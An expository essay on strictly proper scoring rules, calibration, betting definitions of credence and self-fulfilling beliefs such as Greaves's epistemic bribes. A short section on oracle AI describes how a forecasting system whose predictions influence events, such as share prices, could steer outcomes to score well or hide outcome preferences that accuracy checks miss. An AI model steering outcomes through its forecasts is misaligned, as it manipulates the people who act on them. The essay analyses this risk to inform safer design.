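# Whether reporting a probability under a proper scoring rule is choosing an action

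## Scoring rules, honest forecasts and three senses of choosing

A scoring rule is a formula that grades a probability forecast by comparing the stated probability with the outcome. Meteorologists use scoring rules to grade rain forecasts, economists use them to pay experimental subjects, and AI companies use them to train language models. Some scoring rules are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster maximizes its expected score only by stating the probability it believes.

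A forecaster picks a number to earn a good score, which sounds like choosing an action. Yet the forecaster seems to have no stake in which outcome occurs, only in predicting it correctly. Whether both impressions can be right depends largely on whether the forecast can affect the outcome.

### The Brier score and its two parts

Suppose a forecaster believes that rain tomorrow has probability 0.7, and an employer pays the forecaster according to the Brier score. This score is minus the squared difference between the report (the probability the forecaster states) and the outcome, which is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. The highest possible score is 0, which the forecaster gets only if the report equals the outcome.

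The forecaster gives rain a 70% chance. Reporting 0.7 scores −(1 − 0.7)² = −0.09 if it rains and −(0 − 0.7)² = −0.49 if it doesn't, so the expected score is 0.7 × (−0.09) + 0.3 × (−0.49) = −0.21. Reporting 0.8 raises the score to −0.04 if it rains but lowers it to −0.64 if it doesn't, for an expected score of −0.22. Reporting 1 scores 0 if it rains and −1 if it doesn't, for an expected score of −0.30.

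The same sum works for any numbers. Write q for the forecaster's credence, meaning its degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, and p for its report. The expected score is

−q(1 − p)² − (1 − q)p².

Multiplying out gives −q + 2pq − p², and adding and subtracting q² turns this into

−(p − q)² − q(1 − q).

The report p appears only in the term −(p − q)², which is zero when the report equals the credence q and negative otherwise. This term provides the entire incentive for honesty. Reporting 0.8 with a credence of 0.7 lowers the expected score by 0.1² = 0.01, from −0.21 to −0.22.

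The remaining term, −q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the event seems to the forecaster. It is −0.25 for a coin toss, −0.21 for a credence of 0.7, −0.0475 for a credence of 0.95, and zero for a certainty. Someone forecasting rain in a desert will therefore outscore an equally skilled forecaster in Glasgow. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, warn against comparing scores from different sets of occasions.

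As long as the report has no influence on the weather, the forecaster can do nothing about the unpredictability term. It is a fixed cost of the job, and the only thing left to optimize is honesty. (With a performative forecast, one whose publication changes the probability of what it forecasts, the cost is no longer fixed.)

Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, devised his score to stop forecasters from gaming their grades. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that forecasters often found it easier to work out how a forecast would affect their grade than to analyze the weather, so they began "hedging" or "playing the system." He wanted a grading scheme that would not influence forecasters in any undesirable way. He conceded that this is hard to achieve in general, but suggested that probability forecasts were one case where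 it might be possible.

Brier's version adds the squared gaps for rain and for no rain and counts a lower total as better, so its numbers are twice the ones above with the sign reversed. In his illustration, it rained on three occasions out of ten. A forecaster with no skill who said 0.3 every time would have scored 0.42, which is −0.21 in the form above. The actual forecasts scored 0.19, or about −0.10.

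### Strictly proper rules in general

A scoring rule is strictly proper if, for every credence q, the report p = q has a higher expected score than any other report, assuming the report cannot affect the outcome. The word "strictly" excludes rules like a flat fee, which pays the forecaster the same amount for any report and so gives it no incentive to lie or to tell the truth.

Some natural scoring rules are not proper, because a forecaster can expect a better score by misreporting its beliefs. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, considers paying a forecaster the probability it gave to whatever happened. A forecaster who believes in a 70% chance of sun, 20% of cloud and 10% of rain can expect 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.54 by reporting those probabilities, but 0.70 by claiming to be certain of sun. Penalizing the absolute gap between report and outcome, rather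 than the squared gap, also rewards overstated confidence. In an example from Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, a forecaster with a credence of 0.6 lowers its expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47 by reporting 0.65. Under the squared gap, the same report raises the expected penalty from 0.24 to 0.2425.

The other famous strictly proper rule is the log score, the logarithm of the probability the report gave to the outcome that occurred. With a credence of 0.7, reporting 0.7 has an expected log score of about −0.611 and reporting 0.8 about −0.639. Reporting 1 has an expected score of minus infinity, because it gives no probability to a dry day, which the forecaster thinks possible. Developers train language models mostly to predict the next fragment of a text, and the usual training loss is the log score with its sign reversed, as Oesterheld,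 Treutlein and colleagues note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). The rule suits this training because it needs only the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. When there are more than two possible outcomes, it is the only strictly proper rule with this feature, up to rescaling.

There are infinitely many other strictly proper rules, and a single theorem covers them all. For any rule, the expected score of an honest report can be plotted against the credence q as a curve, G(q). For the Brier score, G(q) is −q(1 − q), a bowl-shaped curve that is 0 at both ends and falls to −0.25 in the middle. If the rule is strictly proper, G is strictly convex, which means that a straight line between any two points of the curve passes above it. Conversely, every strictly convex curve yields a strictly proper rule. The score for a report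 p is read from the tangent to the curve at p. The tangent's height at probability 1 is the score if the event happens, and its height at probability 0 is the score if it doesn't.

In the rain example, the tangent to the Brier curve at 0.8 has a height of −0.16 and a slope of 0.6. It reaches −0.04 at the right-hand edge and −0.64 at the left, which are the two Brier scores for a report of 0.8. At 0.7 the tangent has a height of −0.22, which is the expected score for a forecaster with a credence of 0.7 who reports 0.8. The curve has a height of −0.21 there, which is the expected score for reporting 0.7. A tangent to a strictly convex curve lies below it everywhere except where they touch, so a dishonest report always has a lower expected score than an honest one. The difference is the vertical gap between the curve and the tangent at the forecaster's credence.

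Leonard Savage published this picture in 1971, and Gneiting and Raftery later proved a rigorous and more general version. It has a consequence for the question of choice. Each report corresponds to one tangent, and each tangent amounts to a pair of payments, one for rain and one for no rain. A forecaster who files a report has therefore picked one gamble from a menu, whatever else it has done. (Some philosophers go further and define a belief by the bets a person would accept.)

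### The no-influence assumption

*Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) traces the general theorem back past Savage to a 1956 paper by the computer scientist John McCarthy. In a letter to the economist Martin Shubik, McCarthy (1981) recalled that the paper was about how to pay a weatherman so that he will tell you his actual probabilities. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) quotes the paper's assumption (iv), that "neither the forecaster nor the [principal] can influence the predicted event", where the principal is whoever asks for the forecast and pays for it. The condition was therefore there from the beginning, but with weather as the standard example, hardly anyone had cause to worry about it.

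Adding a bonus shows why it matters that the forecaster cannot affect the outcome. Suppose the employer gives the forecaster its Brier score, plus 10 points if it rains. If the forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7, reporting 0.7 has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.21 = 6.79, and reporting 0.8 has 6.78. The forecaster benefits from rain but still reports 0.7. Neyman states that adding a payment that depends only on the outcome leaves a proper rule proper, because the expert has no control over the outcome. If the forecaster had even a little control, the bonus would outweigh the few hundredths of a point at stake in the Brier score. Raising the chance of rain by one percentage point would add 0.1 to the expected value, ten times the loss from reporting 0.8 instead of 0.7.

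The theorem, then, establishes less than people sometimes take from it. It shows that a forecaster without influence has no reason to misreport. It does not show that the forecaster has no stake in what happens, and a long record of honest reports is no evidence of indifference. (Even the first claim needs a forecaster that values every extra point equally. A risk-averse forecaster with the rain bonus might report somewhat less than 0.7, as a cheap insurance against a dry day.)

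McCarthy's solution gives the forecaster a very large stake in the weather. He wanted the weatherman to be honest and to run whatever experiments the client would have thought worth running. According to the letter, this can be achieved by selling the weatherman the client's business and settling the rest with a fair side bet on the weather. The weatherman then cares about rain exactly as much as the client did, which does no harm because he cannot make it rain.

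### Calibration and score

Forecasters also get praise for being calibrated, which is easy to confuse with scoring well. A forecaster is calibrated if its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. Brier's paper includes a table of 85 rain forecasts that fail this test, because it rained half the time when the forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more.

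Ten days with three wet ones, as in Brier's illustration, are enough to show that a calibrated forecaster can score worse than an uncalibrated one. A forecaster who says 0.3 every day is perfectly calibrated and has an average score of −0.21. A second says 0.6 on five days, including all three wet ones, and 0 on the other five. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, since it rained on three of the five 0.6 days, but averages −0.12. A third says 0.9 on each wet day and 0.1 on each dry one. This forecaster is not calibrated, since it rained every time the forecast was 0.9, but has the best average of the three, −0.01.

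A good forecast also depends on information. Gneiting and Raftery describe the aim of forecasting as being as sharp as possible (putting the probability on few outcomes) while staying calibrated. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (2026) cites the corresponding result for scores. Under a strictly proper rule, if two forecasters both make the best use of what they know, the one with additional information can expect the better score.

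Calibration and sharpness don't depend on how the reports and outcomes came to agree. Someone who controls a light switch, for example, can give perfectly calibrated and very sharp forecasts of whether the light will be on.

### Three senses of choosing

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, describes a choice by listing the available actions, the possible states of the world, and a utility for each combination of the two. *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2011) gives an example in which the actions are taking an umbrella and leaving it at home, the states are rain and no rain, and the utilities reflect how much you would mind each of the four results. The article also describes epistemic utility theory, which keeps the states but replaces the actions with possible states of belief, and measures their value purely as beliefs.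 A report under a scoring rule fits the same scheme, with reports as the options and the score as the utility.

That scheme is so permissive that it covers a computer program finding the highest point of a curve as well as the umbrella example. A report fits it too, because something is being maximized, but that doesn't settle whether the report is a choice. People who ask whether a forecaster is choosing usually have a more specific question in mind, and they could mean at least three things.

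The weakest sense of choosing is selection by score. A report is selected because it scores best on an outcome distribution that the forecaster, or whoever built the forecaster, takes as given. For example, a newspaper columnist who keeps a tally of her successful predictions has to say whether it will rain on Saturday. She could give either answer, and she says rain because rain is likelier and a correct prediction adds to her tally. She knows that her answer won't affect the weather.

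Selection for effects is a stronger sense of choosing, in which the forecaster picks the report partly because of what it will cause. Suppose the same columnist has to name a restaurant that will be full on Saturday night. She names a small one because her readers will fill it, though any other small restaurant would have done equally well. She doesn't care where people eat and only wants another success for the tally, but she changes where they eat in order to get it.

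The strongest sense is outcome preference, where the forecaster prefers some outcomes for reasons other than the score. If her sister owns the restaurant, the columnist may predict a full house there even when another prediction would be safer, and accept a worse tally.

The last two senses are easy to confuse, because a forecaster that cares only about its score may still work toward particular outcomes. Under the Brier score, an honest report has an expected score of −0.21 when the credence is 0.7 and −0.0475 when it is 0.95, so a forecaster able to make rain nearly certain would gain by doing so. It would gain just as much by making rain nearly impossible, because rain matters to it only as a way to make the outcome predictable. This forecaster selects for effects but has no outcome preference. Conversely, the forecaster with the rain bonus has an outcome preference, since the bonus is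 not part of its Brier score, but it has no way to act on that preference.

All of these forecasters would give the same report on a question like Saturday's weather, where the report can't affect what happens. A forecaster selected by score would honestly report 0.7, and so would one that wanted predictable outcomes or one that wanted rain. Their reports would differ only where reporting has some influence, and McCarthy's assumption excludes that case.

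A forecast can be "selected because it scored well" even if nothing inside the forecaster weighed up the options. Gneiting and Raftery describe fitting a statistical model by trying different parameter values and keeping those with the best average score on past data. Maximum likelihood is the special case that uses the log score. A model fitted this way may compare no reports when it makes a forecast. The comparison happened earlier, during fitting, and was between sets of parameters.

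### AI systems that only predict

This matters in practice for oracle AI, a proposal in AI safety to build a system that makes forecasts about the world but does not pursue goals of its own. Oesterheld and colleagues explain that such a system could be safer than one that acts, while still being useful for many purposes. A proper scoring rule looks like the obvious thing to train it on. They assume that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to the system, so its reports can be called honest or dishonest.

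The proposal requires only selection by score. But people will act on an oracle's forecasts, so the no-influence assumption will often be false. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of an AI system whose share price predictions affect whether people buy or sell. If such a system selects its reports for their effects, it is steering the market, even though accuracy is the only goal it was given. They regard this as undesirable even when the forecasts are roughly correct. An oracle that preferred certain outcomes would be worse, and its developers could not rule out such a preference by checking the accuracy of its weather forecasts, which don't affect the weather.

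## Philosophical accounts of belief as betting and of stating a belief as an act

Reporting a probability under a proper scoring rule means choosing a gamble. One tradition in the philosophy of probability also ties belief itself to choice. On this view, having a credence of 0.7 in rain just means being disposed to make certain choices when the outcome depends on rain. If this is right, even a forecaster that keeps its beliefs private can't separate them from its choices. Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage developed this tradition, and each connected credence to choice in a different way.

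### Three definitions of credence

Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher, argued in *Truth and Probability* (1926) that the degree of a belief is a causal property, roughly how far we are prepared to act on the belief. He thought that someone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run. The established way to measure a belief was to propose bets and find the worst odds the person would accept. Ramsey thought this method was "fundamentally sound" but inexact, because an extra pound matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, and because some people enjoy gambling while others hate it. He wanted a method that measured desires and beliefs together.

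The method starts from a proposition whose truth the person doesn't care about for its own sake (Ramsey called it ethically neutral). Suppose she is indifferent between two gambles: a holiday if the proposition is true and a book if it is false, or the other way round. Her credence in it must be 1/2, since otherwise she would want the holiday on the likelier side. The proposition can then be used like a fair coin to measure her desires. If she is indifferent between a concert for certain and either gamble, the concert's value is halfway between those of the holiday and the book. Further comparisons place other outcomes on the same scale.

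Suppose a holiday is worth 10 to someone, a new coat 7 and a book 0. If she is indifferent between getting the coat for certain and a gamble that gives her the holiday if it rains and the book if it doesn't, her credence in rain is 0.7. In general, if something worth a is as good to her as a gamble worth b if it rains and c if it doesn't, her credence is (a − c)/(b − c). Elliott's *Ramsey without Ethical Neutrality* offers a new theorem for Ramsey's method that does not need an ethically neutral proposition.

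De Finetti, an Italian statistician, defined a person's credence in rain as her betting quotient, which is the price, as a fraction of the prize, at which she would either buy or sell a ticket that pays if it rains. He required credences to be coherent, meaning that no set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. Someone with quotients of 0.8 for rain and 0.4 for no rain is incoherent. She would pay 80 cents for one ticket and 40 cents for the other, but only one would pay out a dollar, so she would lose 20 cents whether or not it rained.

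De Finetti later replaced bets against a bookmaker with a scoring rule. Berkovitz explains in *On de Finetti’s instrumentalist philosophy of probability* that de Finetti worried one side of a bet might exploit its better information or greater shrewdness, which would give people a reason to name prices other than their real ones. The new scheme has no opponent. A person states a number d and pays the Brier loss with an adjustable scale, ((E − d)/k)², where E is the outcome and the constant k keeps the sums in a range where each extra dollar matters equally. A coherent person does best by stating her credence.

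In *Psychological Probabilities* (1949), the American statistician Savage set out to study probability as a measure of someone's personal certainty. He used John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of utility, which derives the strength of a person's desires from their choices between lotteries with known odds. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), he did without known odds and started from preferences between acts. An act assigns a consequence to every possible state of the world. If you would rather have a prize that depends on rain than the same prize depending on a home win for the local football team, you think rain is more probable than a home win.

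To turn that ranking into numbers, Savage assumed that the states can be divided as finely as necessary. Suppose you regard the 100 tickets in a raffle as equally likely to win. If you would rather stake the prize on rain than on 69 of the tickets, but would rather stake it on 71 tickets than on rain, your credence in rain lies between 0.69 and 0.71. Savage proved that anyone whose preferences obey his axioms behaves as if she were maximizing expected utility with exactly one set of probabilities. Those probabilities are her credences. According to *Leonard Savage, the Ellsberg Paradox, and the Debate on Subjective Probabilities*, decision theorists approved of the result so quickly that Savage had little need to defend it.

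Your choices identify exactly one credence only if we assume that a prize is worth the same to you in every state. Suppose your credence in rain is 0.5, but a dollar is worth twice as much to you when it rains, because you will need a taxi. You will bet exactly like someone with a credence of 2/3 to whom a dollar is always worth the same, and under a Brier score paid in dollars you will report 2/3. In a 1971 letter to Savage, the economist Robert Aumann described a man whose wife faces an operation that he thinks she has an even chance of surviving. He would rather bet on her survival than on a fair coin, because money would mean little to him without her. Because he cares about the outcome, his choices suggest a higher credence than he has.

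### The report as a menu choice

Under the Brier score, each report p is a lottery that pays −(1 − p)² if the event happens and −p² if it doesn't. Reporting 0 pays −1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, while reporting 0.5 pays −0.25 either way. An employer could list each lottery's two payments, leave out the probabilities, and ask the forecaster to tick a line. The incentives would be the same, and even someone who had never heard of probability could file a report this way.

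Equivalently, the forecaster can be read as accepting a range of small bets. Savage developed this reading in *Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* (1971), and the statistician Mark Schervish extended it in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors* (1989). Suppose a forecaster must report a multiple of 0.1 and starts at 0, where it owes a dollar if it rains and nothing otherwise. It can now buy up to ten tickets, each of which pays 20 cents if it rains. The first costs 1 cent, the next 3 cents, then 5, and so on up to 19 cents.

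With a credence of 0.7, the forecaster values each ticket at 14 cents. It buys the seven that cost 13 cents or less, for a total of 49 cents. If the day is dry, it loses the 49 cents. If it rains, it collects $1.40, pays the dollar it owes and ends up 9 cents down. These losses, in dollars, are the two Brier scores for a report of 0.7. Reporting 0.8 means also buying the eighth ticket, which costs 15 cents but is worth 14 to the forecaster. That one-cent difference is the expected penalty for the exaggeration. With finer steps, the tickets become smaller and more numerous, and a report of p amounts to buying every ticket priced below p per dollar of prize.

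Schervish showed that every proper scoring rule breaks down into bets in this way. The rules differ in how much is staked at each price. The Brier score stakes the same amount at every price, while the log score's stake at price c is proportional to 1/(c(1 − c)). The log score's stake is therefore about 25 times larger at 0.99 than at 0.5, so it penalizes overconfidence near certainty heavily. A strictly proper rule must have something at stake in every interval of prices. If an employer withdrew the tickets priced between 0.6 and 0.8, forecasters with credences of 0.65 and 0.75 would have no reason to give different reports.

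A scored report is literally a choice between lotteries, or a standing order to buy bets below a certain price. People who accept the betting view also claim that the credence was already such an order and that the report merely carries it out, which is much harder to defend.

### Bets that change the odds

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek, in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007), argue that betting measures belief badly and cannot define it. Ramsey had already raised some of the problems. A puritan who refuses every bet on principle, for example, still has opinions about the weather. Betting theorists can answer many such cases by changing how they measure belief, for instance by paying in something other than money or by using de Finetti's penalties instead of a bookmaker.

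But if a credence is defined as a betting quotient, no adjustments should be needed. A keen gambler's quotients would be her credences, so they couldn't misstate them. Berkovitz credits Eriksson and Hájek with this point and uses it to defend de Finetti, arguing that he must have thought of betting as a way to measure credences, since he worried about such distortions. De Finetti called his definition "operational", but explained that he meant one based on "a criterion which allows us to measure" probability, and he described opinions as not directly observable. Berkovitz admits that de Finetti was sometimes careless about this, and others think he wavered. If Berkovitz is right, the objection doesn't apply to de Finetti, because he never held that a credence is a disposition to bet.

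Ramsey noticed a more basic problem, that "the proposal of a bet may inevitably alter" a person's state of opinion. He compared this to measuring an electric field with a charge that disturbs it. In *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) base their case against the betting view on this kind of disturbance. One of their examples, from Hájek, is a person who is confident she will fall asleep tonight but would lie awake trying if she had money on it.

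The definition does badly here, as some invented numbers show. Her credence that she will be asleep by midnight is 0.9. If she bought a ticket that pays a dollar if she is asleep by then, the chance would fall to 0.5, so she would buy at any price under 50 cents. If she sold one, she would profit by staying awake, and the chance would fall to 0.1, so she would sell at any price over 10 cents. She would therefore take either side of the bet at any price between 10 and 50 cents, a range that does not include 90 cents, the price matching her credence.

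In Rabinowicz and Eriksson's general formula, the most a person should pay for a bet on an event, per dollar of prize, is her credence that the event would happen if she made the bet, given that she has the opportunity to make it. This equals her ordinary credence only when neither the opportunity nor the bet has any bearing on the event.

Being offered a bet can itself change your credence. If a stranger offers you a bet on a horse, you may suspect that he knows something. Darren Bradley and Hannes Leitgeb (2006) reply that such cases do not undermine the betting view, because your betting rate still matches the credence you have after hearing the offer. Rabinowicz and Eriksson answer that the bet was supposed to reveal the credence you had before the offer. This seems right, at least if the betting view is meant to cover the beliefs of people who are not being offered a bet, which is nearly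 everyone at any given time.

The reply also fails when the offer doesn't change your credence. Bradley and Leitgeb themselves describe a bet on a fair coin in which, if the coin lands heads, all the money will secretly be fake. You still think heads has probability 1/2, but you won't bet on it at even odds, since you would either win worthless notes or lose real ones. As in Aumann's marriage example, the value of the payoff depends on the event you are betting on. Your credence also needn't change for you to refuse a bookmaker who asks you to agree on a price before he tells you whether you are buying or selling.

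One kind of example is weaker. Suppose you are confident that you are not a gambler, and someone offers you a bet on that. Accepting would be evidence that you are a gambler, though it wouldn't make you one. You should take that evidence into account under evidential decision theory, which judges an act partly by what it indicates, but ignore it under causal decision theory, which counts only what the act brings about. Rabinowicz and Eriksson concede that causal decision theorists should reject this example, but the sleeper example works on either theory.

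The interference objection succeeds against defining credence by betting, but it succeeds against measuring credence by betting only where interference occurs. A penalty scheme for last year's rainfall, run by someone who knows no more than you do, still measures your credence as well as before. Interference does occur with a performative forecast. A scored report is a bundle of bets, and if publishing it changes the probability of the event, the forecaster is in the sleeper's position. To infer the forecaster's credence from the published number, an employer then has to know how publishing it affected that probability.

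### Believers without preferences

Eriksson and Hájek also imagine a Zen monk who has credences but no preferences. He is fairly sure it will rain, but he doesn't care whether it does, or whether he is rich or dry. Offered any bet on rain at any price, he is indifferent between buying, selling and walking away. By the betting definition, every number is his fair price, so he has no particular credence in rain, even though he seems to have one.

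A betting theorist can reply that a credence is a disposition to bet *if one cared about winning*. But the theorist must then explain how the indifferent monk comes to care, and whatever makes him care might also change his beliefs. If he suddenly wanted a prize for rain, he might become a wishful or nervous thinker. The theorist can stipulate that his beliefs stay fixed while his desires change, but this makes the definition circular because it uses belief to define belief.

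Ramsey could give a better reply. If a credence is a state that normally combines with desires to produce action, the monk can have the credence without the desires. His belief is still the kind of state that guides choices, even though it guides none of his. Ramsey moved further from a psychological definition in 1929. His postscript *Probability and Partial Belief* recast subjective probability as a consistency condition on the theory that we act to maximize expected utility. The monk maximizes nothing, so that theory does not apply to him and he is not a counterexample to it.

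The example of the monk refutes the simple view that a credence is a set of preferences between bets. It is less clear that it refutes the looser view, since people may be able to imagine him only because they already know what such beliefs do in everyone else. Eriksson and Hájek prefer to leave credence undefined, as a primitive concept that we understand through its place in our theories of evidence and action. This allows the monk to have a credence, but it explains less about what makes that credence 0.7 rather than 0.6.

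The monk bears on whether reporting a probability is a choice because he can forecast without wanting anything. He might say "70%" when a visitor asks about rain, but he would have no reason to prefer the possible Brier scores for that report to those for any other.

### Holding, asserting and submitting

Someone offered a thousand dollars to have a credence of 0.9 in snow next July can't earn it simply by deciding to. She could look for evidence, or perhaps find a hypnotist, and those would be acts, but she can't adopt the credence for money the way she could raise her arm for money. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes credences as the states we report when we say things like "I'm 70% sure I switched off the gas." People have them even while asleep. Epistemic utility theory can evaluate credences by scoring them as if they were options, but that doesn't make holding one an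 act.

If someone offers her the thousand dollars for *saying* that snow has probability 0.9, she can say it at once. Asserting a probability is an act. It has an audience, and the speaker can lie, joke or be tactful. A person can do it without being paid and without comparing that probability with any other.

Submitting a probability for a score is also an act, but a different one. The person chooses a lottery and needs no audience, since the probability can be submitted in a sealed envelope. The choice needn't express a belief either, because someone who has never thought about snow in July can pick a probability at random. People often form an opinion only after they are asked for one. Berkovitz points out that people invited to bet on something they have never considered would have to work out a probability on the spot. In that case, the bet doesn't measure a credence they already had.

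An honest, self-interested report can even differ from what the forecaster believes. If the person with incoherent credences of 0.8 in rain and 0.4 in no rain weights the possible penalties by those numbers, she minimizes her total by reporting 0.8/(0.8 + 0.4), or about 0.67, for rain. Berkovitz gives the general formula. She reports 0.67 without meaning to deceive, because that report gives her the lottery that looks best to her, although her credence in rain is 0.8.

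A forecast published under a scoring rule is both an assertion, which readers react to, and a submission, which the score depends on. A newspaper could separate the two by printing one number and sealing another, but it would then have to tell readers which number would be scored.

### Predicting one's own report

If the report is a choice, a thoughtful forecaster may have to predict its own report, as it would predict anything else that affects the event. Some philosophers deny that anyone can predict a choice while still deliberating about it. Isaac Levi, in *The Covenant of Reason* (1997), held that deliberation crowds out prediction. He argued that to deliberate, you must regard each option as something you might do. If you are also certain that you will choose rationally, you must give every inferior option probability zero. Those options are then no longer open to you, so the advice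 to choose the best option has none left to rule out.

Levi's argument depends on the agent being certain that they won't do what they have decided against. But anyone who has eaten cake after deciding not to has grounds for a nonzero credence that they will act against a decision.

Wolfgang Spohn (1977) used betting to argue that you have no credence about an action you are still deciding whether to take. Suppose you are choosing between going to the cinema, worth $5 to you, and staying at home, worth $8. Someone offers you a ticket that costs $5 and pays $10 if you go to the cinema. You accept, because the $5 profit raises the value of going to $10. If the ticket instead cost $2 and paid $4, the $2 profit would raise the value of going to only $7, so you would refuse and stay at home. Both tickets cost half their prize, but your response depends on the size of the profit, so you have no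 stable betting quotient for going to the cinema. If credences are betting quotients, you have no credence about going either.

Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that this argument proves too much, because it implies that you have no credence in anything you will ever do or anything your actions might influence. For example, a large enough profit on a bet could get you to the cinema next March, though you aren't deliberating about next March now. You could avoid this conclusion by supposing that people forget their bets before they act, but Rabinowicz and Eriksson say that the more outlandish the supposition, the less the betting view explains what credences are.

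Spohn's example, like the sleeper's, involves a bet that changes the odds. It shows that betting can't measure your credence about your own pending act. Concluding that you have no such credence requires defining credence by betting, and this kind of interference has already undermined that definition.

The philosopher James Joyce (2002), replying to Levi, also defended self-prediction. He argued that beliefs about one's own pending acts are special because the agent can make them true, so that deciding to do something supplies the evidence that one will do it. Hájek defended credences about one's own pending acts in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction* (2016). Everyday experience seems to support them both. A diner who nearly always orders the lasagne can seriously consider the menu and still expect to order the lasagne.

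A forecaster whose announcement affects the outcome needs these credences more than the diner does. Suppose a central bank's forecaster must announce either a low or a high probability of a run on a bank. A run has probability 0.2 after the low announcement and 0.9 after the high one. If she thinks she is equally likely to make either announcement, her credence in a run is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55. If she is 90% sure she will make the low one, her credence is 0.27. As she decides which announcement to make, her credence moves towards 0.2 or 0.9.

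If Levi and Spohn are right, she has no overall credence in a run until she has decided what to announce, so she has nothing to report when told to report what she believes. If Joyce, Rabinowicz and Hájek are right, which seems likelier, she has a credence, but it shifts with her intentions while she is trying to identify it. A forecaster who only wanted the best expected score would have an easier task, because she could calculate the expected score of each announcement from the 0.2 and the 0.9 without predicting her own choice.

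## Thought experiments in which a belief changes what it is about

The central bank's forecaster affects the chance of a run only by announcing her forecast. Philosophers have also invented cases in which merely having a belief changes the facts. These cases pose a problem for epistemic utility theory, which scores credences for accuracy much as an employer scores forecasts. If accuracy is what makes credences good, a rational person should apparently have whichever credences would turn out most accurate. But when a credence influences what it is about, following that advice means selecting beliefs, rather than reports, for their effects.

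The best-known cases come from Hilary Greaves's *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013).

### Promotion and Leap

Alice is up for promotion, and her insecure boss prefers people who lack confidence. She is a hopeless actor, so he can see how confident she really is. If her credence that she will get the promotion is x, her chance of getting it is 1 − x. A credence of 0.3 gives her a chance of 0.7, so she seems to have been too pessimistic. If she corrects her credence to 0.7, the chance drops to 0.3. Only a credence of 1/2 equals the chance it produces. (Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point.)

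A credence of 1/2 also has the best expected accuracy. The Brier loss is the Brier score without its minus sign, so lower is better. Alice's expected loss is (1 − x)(1 − x)² + x·x², which is 1 for a credence of 0, 0.37 for 0.3 and 0.25 for 1/2. Greaves took 1/2 to be the only rational credence here. The two standards agree only because the case is symmetrical. If the chance were 1 − x/2, the fixed point would be 2/3, but a credence of 5/8 would have a slightly lower expected loss.

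In Leap, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and confidence helps him. Greaves specifies that if he jumps with credence x in his success, his chance of success is exactly x. Every credence from 0 to 1 is therefore a fixed point, so whatever credence Bob has will match his chance of success.

Some of his credences are more accurate than others, though. His expected loss is x(1 − x), which is 0.25 for a credence of 1/2 and zero for a credence of 0 or 1. In the rain example, this was the unpredictability term, which the forecaster could not reduce, but Bob can remove it by being certain. His prediction is then correct whether he expects success and clears the chasm or expects failure and falls in. Greaves felt pulled in two directions, because only the extreme credences are sure to match the truth, but any credence matches the chance.

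### Emily's bribe

In Greaves's hardest case, Imps, Emily is walking through a garden where a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of the ten will come out to play with a chance of 1 − x/2. If Emily believes what she sees, x is 1 and each child has a 1/2 chance of coming out. If she can somehow bring x down to 0, all ten will come out, and she can be certain that they will.

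Suppose we average the Brier loss over these eleven propositions. If Emily follows the evidence, she has no loss on the child on the grass. She has a credence of 1/2 in each of the others, which costs her 1/4 whether or not that child comes out. Her average loss is (0 + 10 × 1/4)/11 = 10/44, or about 0.23. If she takes what Greaves calls the epistemic bribe, she loses 1 on the child on the grass and nothing on the others, for an average of 1/11, or about 0.09. One absurd belief buys ten perfect ones. (With only four children in the summerhouse, she would break even.)

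Changing the scoring rule does not solve the problem. Konek and Levinstein (2017), in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, point out that for any measure of accuracy, there is some case in which taking a bribe increases total expected accuracy. Under the log score, for example, a credence of 0 in something true gives an infinite loss, so Emily would refuse the bribe in Greaves's version. But she could still reduce her total expected loss from 6.93 to 4.29 by lowering her credence in the child on the grass to 0.1, since each of the other children would then have a 95% chance of coming out.

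Greaves concluded that treating belief as a means to accuracy does not fit our ordinary idea of rational belief. She applied several decision theories to her cases, including causal and evidential decision theory, and none gave the intuitive answer in Imps. She conceded that intuitions about the case are divided. Still, most people would probably say that Emily should believe in a child she can plainly see, no matter how many of her other beliefs become less accurate as a result.

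Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, objects to all such trade-offs between beliefs. He compares them to the trade-offs that make some ethical theories implausible, in which one person suffers so that others can be better off. He argues that whether a belief promotes the truth of your *other* beliefs has no bearing on whether you should have it. On this view, even if Emily's belief about the child on the grass makes her beliefs about the summerhouse more accurate, that is no reason for her to hold it.

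### Direction of fit

Konek and Levinstein think accuracy can be the basic good of belief without requiring Emily to take the bribe. Their reply draws on a story in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). A man goes shopping with a list, and a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The list says butter, but the man puts margarine in his basket. His mistake is in the shopping, and he can't fix it by crossing out "butter" and writing "margarine". But if the detective's record says butter, the mistake is in the record, and she should correct it.

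Beliefs and desires differ in what philosophers call direction of fit, because a belief is supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to fit a desire. Actions are good if they make the world fit our desires, so we judge them by what they cause. Beliefs are good if they are accurate, and a belief is no better for having caused its own accuracy. Konek and Levinstein give the example of God believing that there is light when there isn't. The belief is inaccurate until the light appears, even if the belief causes it to appear.

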